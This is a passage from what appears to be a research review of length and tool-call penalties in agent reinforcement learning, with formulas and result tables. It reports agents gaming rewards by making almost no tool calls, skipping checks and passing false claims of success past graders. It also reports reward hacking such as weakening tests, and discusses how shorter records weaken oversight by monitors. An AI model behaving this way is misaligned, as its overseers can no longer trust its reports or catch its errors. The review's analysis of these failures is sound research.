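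The causes are just as hard to separate in work by coding agents. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, describes a test in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs, and the code becomes more verbose in most trajectories. Telling the agents to write good code makes it less verbose at the start, but it then deteriorates as fast as it does without that instruction. The review names reward models' preference for length and GRPO's length term as plausible causes, but notes that the research on both didn't examine code quality directly.

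To separate the causes, researchers would need several training runs with the same starting model, tasks, group size and number of updates, changing only one other factor in each comparison.

| Possible cause | What to change |
|---|---|
| Efficiency wording | remove that line from the rubric |
| Groups in which every attempt succeeds | leave them out of training |
| Limits on tokens, turns or time | raise the limit |
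| The grader's preference for length | use a program to check success instead |
| A rubric that mostly rewards added content | give more weight to criteria about errors and irrelevance |
| The length term | divide by a constant, but keep the division by the standard deviation |

Researchers should measure the length of successful and failed attempts separately on a fixed set of tasks, since the overall average can hide opposite changes in the two. They should also compare runs at similar success rates, because an agent that learns to solve harder tasks may need more steps to do so. Each setting needs several runs because results can vary a lot between them.

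Liu and colleagues changed the training formula while a program supplied the rewards, and Plesner and colleagues changed the grader while keeping GRPO. Neither team varied both, and neither trained agents on long tasks. Developers who only want shorter attempts can add a computed length penalty without knowing what causes the change in length, but that cause will remain and will either counteract the penalty or add to it.

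## Explicit rewards for using fewer tokens

A developer who wants shorter attempts can make the number of tokens or tool calls part of the reward. Software can count these, so this part of the reward needs no grader. The hard part is deciding how many tokens a task should take and how much success to give up for a shorter attempt.

The savings can be large because the number of tokens an agent processes grows faster than its number of steps. Each tool result stays in the context, and the model processes it again at every later step. If each step of the Myrtle Beach trip adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads the whole context each time, it reads 55,000 tokens over ten steps and 210,000 over twenty. Caching makes rereading cheaper. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) prices a cached input token at a tenth of a new one in its cost estimates for coding agents. But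 even with caching, long attempts keep users waiting and can fill the context before the agent has answered.

Much of this work is also unnecessary. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a language model examine 221 attempts at GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. The model judged that the agents could have dropped or merged 68% of their tool calls without losing the evidence for their answers.

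Asking an agent in its prompt to be brief doesn't work well. When Ye and colleagues put a call budget in the prompt, a 9-billion-parameter agent made slightly more calls (8.50 instead of 8.26), and its success rate fell from 40.2% to 35.4%. In *SlimSearcher*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) told a research agent to minimise its tokens and calls. On GAIA, the agent made 9% fewer calls but lost about two points of accuracy.

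### Four prices for a long success

Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, trained a 4-billion-parameter coding agent with a mild penalty. A successful attempt earns the full reward of 1 up to a free allowance of N tokens. Beyond that, an attempt of n tokens earns

R = 1 − α × ln(n / N)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If α is 0.1, for example, a success that uses twice the allowance gets a reward of 0.93, and each further doubling lowers the reward by another 0.07. The count includes everything the agent writes, including its reasoning and tool calls, but not the tools' outputs. Failures get 0 regardless of length.

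SlimSearcher compares each success with the shortest success in its group. If an attempt has length L and the shortest success has length L_min, the reward is multiplied by

2e^(−ρ) / (e^(−ρ) + 1), where ρ = L / L_min − 1

An attempt that uses twice as many tokens as the shortest successful attempt gets a multiplier of 0.54. A second multiplier applies the same penalty to tool calls, so an attempt with twice the tokens and twice the calls gets a combined multiplier of 0.29.

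CARE-PO counts tool calls instead of tokens and gives each task its own budget before training starts. Its multiplier is

1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ × (1 − u))

where u is the number of calls divided by the budget, and γ sets how steeply the price rises. Repeated calls count twice. The method also adds to u the share of the necessary evidence that the agent never found, so missing half the evidence costs as much as spending half a budget.

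Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HMPO*, use the harshest rule. The budget b is the median length of the correct attempts in the group. A correct attempt shorter than b earns

R = min(1, cos(πn / 2b) + 0.8)

and every other attempt earns 0. The reward stays at 1 up to about 87% of the budget, falls to 0.8 just below it, and then drops to nothing. A correct answer of median length therefore earns the same as a wrong one.

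The table shows the reward for a success under each rule, at different lengths relative to the rule's own reference. The CARE-PO row uses a γ of 1 and assumes the agent found all the evidence. The SlimSearcher row leaves out the multiplier for tool calls.

| Design | Reference | Half the reference | Equal to it | Twice | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrogNano, α = 0.1 | fixed allowance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
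| SlimSearcher | shortest success in the group | impossible | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| CARE-PO | fixed budget for the task | 1.23 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| HMPO | median success in the group | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GRPO converts these rewards into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In a group with both successes and failures, the gap between them accounts for most of the standard deviation, so FrogNano's 0.07 difference stays small. If every attempt succeeded, GRPO would scale that 0.07 up to a full-sized update, as it would any small difference. Kim and colleagues avoid this by first discarding groups in which every attempt has the same outcome, and only then applying the length penalty.

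### Targets that keep moving

A reference taken from the agent's own attempts changes as the agent learns. Suppose an agent usually plans the trip in nine calls, and the shortest success in a group takes seven. Training under SlimSearcher's rule makes seven-call plans more common. Eventually one attempt succeeds in five calls, perhaps because it skipped the check on the hotel's minimum stay and got lucky. Five calls then becomes that group's target, and a seven-call plan gets a multiplier of 0.80. The formula does not account for when the remaining calls are worth making.

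HMPO's median also tightens in this way. Over a training run, responses shrank from about 16,000 tokens to 4,000. Accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems was 85.2% before training and 84.6% at step 16, but fell sharply after step 20, so Zheng and colleagues stop training early. They also tried a fixed budget of 12,000 tokens, with a slightly different setting for the reward. Responses levelled off at around 14,000 tokens in training, and token use on the benchmarks fell by only 12%, compared with 46% for the median. Many answers were already under the fixed budget, so shortening them earned no extra reward.

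CARE-PO sets a separate budget for each task because a single fixed budget suits some tasks better than others. Before training, a language model reduces a successful attempt at the task to its essential steps, and the number of steps becomes the budget. A second prompt checks the estimate. The budget then stays the same however short the agent's attempts become.

With a fixed budget, the agent can still earn more by using fewer calls than the budget allows, but the gains shrink. If the budget is six calls, a success in three calls earns 1.23 and a success in two earns 1.29. SlimSearcher's rule for tool calls puts more pressure on the agent to keep cutting. If the shortest success took two calls, it would earn 1, and the attempt with three would earn 0.76.

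Ye and colleagues compared CARE-PO with OTC-PO, an earlier method whose target is the fewest tool calls among the group's correct attempts. A 27-billion-parameter model trained with OTC-PO almost stopped using tools after step 300, averaging 0.01 calls per attempt, while CARE-PO's agents kept using them throughout. The moving target may not be the only reason for the collapse, since OTC-PO did not collapse with the two smaller models. CARE-PO also has other safeguards, including a penalty for missing evidence and a known successful attempt added to every group. If the agent's own attempts all fail without searching, the successful example raises the group's average reward, so the failures get negative advantages instead of zero.

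### What the agents saved

The next table gives one main result for each design. HERO is the method from Li and colleagues' study of coding agents. The last row comes from *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), in which a small model is trained to assign parts of a problem to other models and tools.

| Design and test | Compared with | Success rate | Tokens or calls per task |
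|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-PO, 27B model, GAIA | untrained model | 51.3% → 57.4% | 10.7 → 5.2 calls |
| SlimSearcher, GAIA | agent before this training | 68.2% → 70.9% | 20.6 → 10.6 calls |
| FrogNano, SWE-bench Verified | previous round of training | 53.4% → 58.3% | 16,300 → 13,200 tokens written |
| HMPO, 9B model, five benchmarks | untrained model | 82.8% → 82.8% | 23,100 → 12,400 tokens |
| HERO, 4B model, SWE-bench Verified | ordinary GRPO | 37.4% → 40.0% | 6.8 → 4.5 million tokens read and written |
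| Orchestrator, mathematics | looser target for tool costs | 82.3% → 79.2% | 55,100 → 47,200 tokens |

Most of these comparisons flatter the length reward. Reinforcement learning usually raises success rates by itself, so a comparison with an untrained model mixes the benefits of training with the effect of the penalty. FrogNano's third round introduced the penalty, but it also used a new set of practice tasks. (The size of that round's gain is uncertain too, because Kim and colleagues' main results put it at 3.6 points instead of the 4.9 in the table.)

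Xie and colleagues ran a better test by training a second model with and without the efficiency multipliers. On four benchmarks, the multipliers cut tool calls by 21% to 37%. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.1 points on three benchmarks and rose by 5.8 points on GAIA. These results suggest that the agent made far fewer calls with little or no loss of accuracy. They don't establish that making fewer calls improved accuracy, because their version of GAIA has only 103 questions and the rise amounts to about six of them.

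Making fewer calls can also lower an agent's success rate more on some tasks than on others. CARE-PO lets the user choose between low and high effort with a tag in the prompt. At low effort, the 9-billion-parameter agent made 59% fewer calls on GAIA with almost the same success rate. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that mostly need two facts, its success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and was still only 70.4% at high effort. Few of the calls on these questions are redundant, so an agent that has learned to make fewer calls soon drops ones it needs.

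The orchestrator shows the trade-off most directly, because Yuan and colleagues changed only the target. They measure tool use in units. A solver that samples four answers counts as 4 units, most other tools count as 1, and plain searches and code runs count as 0. An attempt gets full marks for tool use up to the target, and these marks fall to zero at twice the target.

| Target for tool costs | Accuracy | Tokens |
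|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 79.20% | 47,200 |
| 8 units | 82.34% | 55,063 |
| 12 units | 83.05% | 58,900 |
| 16 units | 83.18% | 62,300 |

Halving the target from 8 to 4 lowered the score by 3.14 points and reduced token use by 14%. Doubling it from 8 to 16 raised the score by only 0.84 points and increased token use by 13%. Under the tightest target, a single call to the four-answer solver uses up the whole allowance. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop in score to the orchestrator checking one tool's answer against another's less often.

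### Success first, then length

Coding agents are a demanding test because they may take dozens of steps and have to explore unfamiliar code. Li and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO made their agents better but also made them use many more tokens. A 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose from 32.8% to 37.4%, while its token use rose from 4.5 million to 6.8 million per task.

The HERO method calculates separate advantages for success and for length. The length advantage has no effect until more than 60% of the attempts in a group succeed, after which its weight rises from zero to 0.3. A final rule prevents the total advantage from being negative for a successful attempt or positive for a failed one. HERO therefore never directly discourages a long successful attempt, though it may encourage a short one more.

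HERO's length comparison is also gentler than SlimSearcher's. It compares each attempt with the median length of attempts that had the same outcome, and an attempt gains nothing by being shorter than that median. If six of eight successful trip plans recheck the hotel's rules and two skip the check, the median is the longer length, so skipping the check brings no benefit. If most of the successful plans skip the check, the median is the shorter length and the check is no longer protected.

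HERO also penalises individual turns in which the model was unusually certain of every token it wrote. Li and colleagues had found that these turns more often contained repeated calls, faulty commands or long stretches of reading without edits.

The team trained the same model with four other length rewards on the same 640 tasks:

| Training method | Success rate, SWE-bench Verified | Tokens per task |
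|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 4.5 million |
| GRPO | 37.4% | 6.8 million |
| Training Efficient | 37.4% | 6.4 million |
| SlimSearcher | 37.6% | 6.3 million |
| OTC-GRPO | 32.4% | 4.0 million |
| LASER | 33.2% | 3.4 million |
| HERO | 40.0% | 4.5 million |
| HERO without its success-first rules | 29.2% | 2.1 million |

Two of the competing methods saved few tokens compared with GRPO, and the other two lost nearly all the improvement from training. SlimSearcher, which made large savings on web research, saved only 7% here. Li and colleagues mostly used the settings from each method's own paper, which may not suit coding, so careful tuning might narrow HERO's lead. The last row is stronger evidence because it compares HERO with a version of itself that lacks the rules putting success first. Without those rules, the agent used less than half as many tokens but did worse than before any training.

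### Saving the wrong tokens

An agent rewarded for making fewer tool calls can earn that reward by making almost none. When Xie and colleagues removed the condition that only correct answers earn the efficiency reward, their agent averaged 0.07 calls on GAIA and its accuracy fell to 13.6%. It still wrote more than 4,000 tokens per question but had almost stopped looking things up.

Rewarding failed attempts for being short can also lead an agent to stop early. Yuan and colleagues add the efficiency reward to the reward for a correct answer, but give it to failed attempts too. If the other parts of the reward are equal, a wrong answer within both the token and cost targets earns as much as a correct answer at double both targets. They also reward the orchestrator for using several tools, which counteracts the incentive to give up. In CARE-PO, a failed attempt earns credit only for the evidence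 it found, so an agent that quits before searching gets nothing.

Some savings come from dropping useful work. On GAIA, Ye and colleagues had a model label the calls that their 9-billion-parameter agent no longer made at low effort. The model labeled 58% of them repetitive, 20% uninformative and 21% necessary. The agent's overall success rate barely changed, partly because it got stuck less often. Before training, 15.6% of its attempts reached the 20-call limit, and almost all of those gave wrong answers. After training, only 1.4% reached the limit. An average success rate can therefore stay steady even when an agent skips necessary calls.

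But a length penalty doesn't always make agents skip their checks. Kim and colleagues trained a coding agent for five rounds and included the penalty in the last three. In paired attempts at the same tasks, the agent ran some kind of check 53.4% of the time before training and 94.3% after. Tests determined the reward, and successful attempts were more likely to include a test after the final edit, so checking raised the reward by more than the penalty lowered it. That might not hold with a heavier penalty or a grader that overlooked untested code.

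Penalizing token use can also reduce exploration, and this loss is the hardest to see. An agent may have to learn a long solution before it can find a short one. In Li and colleagues' run, token use rose until step 40 and then fell, while the success rate stayed high. A full-strength penalty from the start would have worked against that early rise. HMPO's rule has a particular problem with hard tasks. If only one attempt in a group is correct, its length is also the median, so the formula gives it no reward and the agent learns nothing from it.

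Shorter attempts are no more likely to be correct. When Kim and colleagues took the shortest of three attempts at each coding task, 60.4% were correct, compared with 61.5% for an attempt chosen at random.

### When the grader accepts a short failure

All these experiments used tests or known answers to determine success. On an open-ended task, a grader has to judge success, so a brevity bonus reserved for successes also goes to failed attempts that the grader wrongly passes. These attempts are often short, because claiming to have done a step, such as checking a hotel's rules, takes fewer tokens than doing it.

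The table gives the advantages under GRPO for four attempts at the trip. Two attempts succeed, one produces a short plan with a false claim that it meets every requirement, and one fails in a way the grader detects. The FrogNano figures use an allowance of 8,000 tokens and an α of 0.1, while the SlimSearcher figures use only the token multiplier.

| Attempt | Tokens | No length reward | FrogNano | SlimSearcher | HMPO |
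|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 10,000 | +0.58 | +0.57 | −0.10 | −0.58 |
| Real success | 12,000 | +0.58 | +0.53 | −0.44 | −0.58 |
| False claim, accepted | 4,000 | +0.58 | +0.63 | +1.62 | +1.73 |
| Failure, rejected | 9,000 | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1.08 | −0.58 |

Without a length reward, the false claim scores as well as the real successes. FrogNano's penalty puts it slightly ahead of them. Under SlimSearcher's rule, the false claim counts as the shortest success and its length becomes the target for the others, so training discourages both real successes. If the grader had rejected the false claim, the real successes would have had advantages of +1.10 and +0.89. HMPO treats the real successes the same as the failure.

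One grading mistake per group is enough to cause this. If three of a group's eight attempts are short failures, and the grader has an independent 15% chance of accepting each one, it will accept at least one of them in 39% of groups.

HERO's threshold is vulnerable in a different way, because wrongly accepted failures inflate the agent's measured success rate. If the grader accepts every success and 30% of failures, an agent that succeeds half the time will appear to succeed 65% of the time. That is enough to switch on the length reward before the agent is ready. CARE-PO offers some protection by penalizing an accepted plan with no evidence behind it as if it had used the full budget. But a language model also judges how much evidence the agent found, so this protection depends on a second grader.

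Developers who must use a grader can limit the damage by choosing a fixed allowance and a weak penalty. They can also restrict the length bonus to tasks where a program confirms success.

### Shorter records and oversight

A length reward also changes the record that people and monitoring models read. Some of the text it removes is of no use to them. In one mathematics example from Zheng and colleagues, the reasoning shrank from 41,349 characters to 7,483 with the same correct answer. The longer version contained repeated checks of whether a number could be negative, all with the same result. Since graders tend to do worse on very long inputs, cutting such repetition could make an agent's mistakes easier to find.

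The penalty can also remove text that explains the agent's actions. FrogNano's agent wrote about 540 tokens per step before the penalty and about 390 in the round that introduced it, while taking slightly more steps. The untrained model wrote only about 290, so the penalty didn't make the agent unusually terse. But the penalty applies equally to a sentence that reveals why the agent edited a test and one that repeats the task.

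How much this matters depends on what evidence the overseer uses. Kim and colleagues searched their agent's attempts for reward hacking, such as weakening a test or looking up the official fix. They started from commands, file edits and claims of success, then had language models review the suspicious cases. They confirmed hacking attempts in at most about 3% of trajectories. Most of this evidence would remain if the agent stopped explaining itself, because it would still have to run the command or edit the file, but a monitor that looks for stated intentions would lose more of its evidence.

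Those figures don't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the training tasks also changed between rounds. A direct test would train two agents that differ only in the length reward, give both sets of attempts to the same monitor, and compare how much known misconduct it catches in each. In the meantime, developers can reduce the risk by penalizing only tool calls and not reasoning, as CARE-PO does, though an agent may then write more to make up for searching less.
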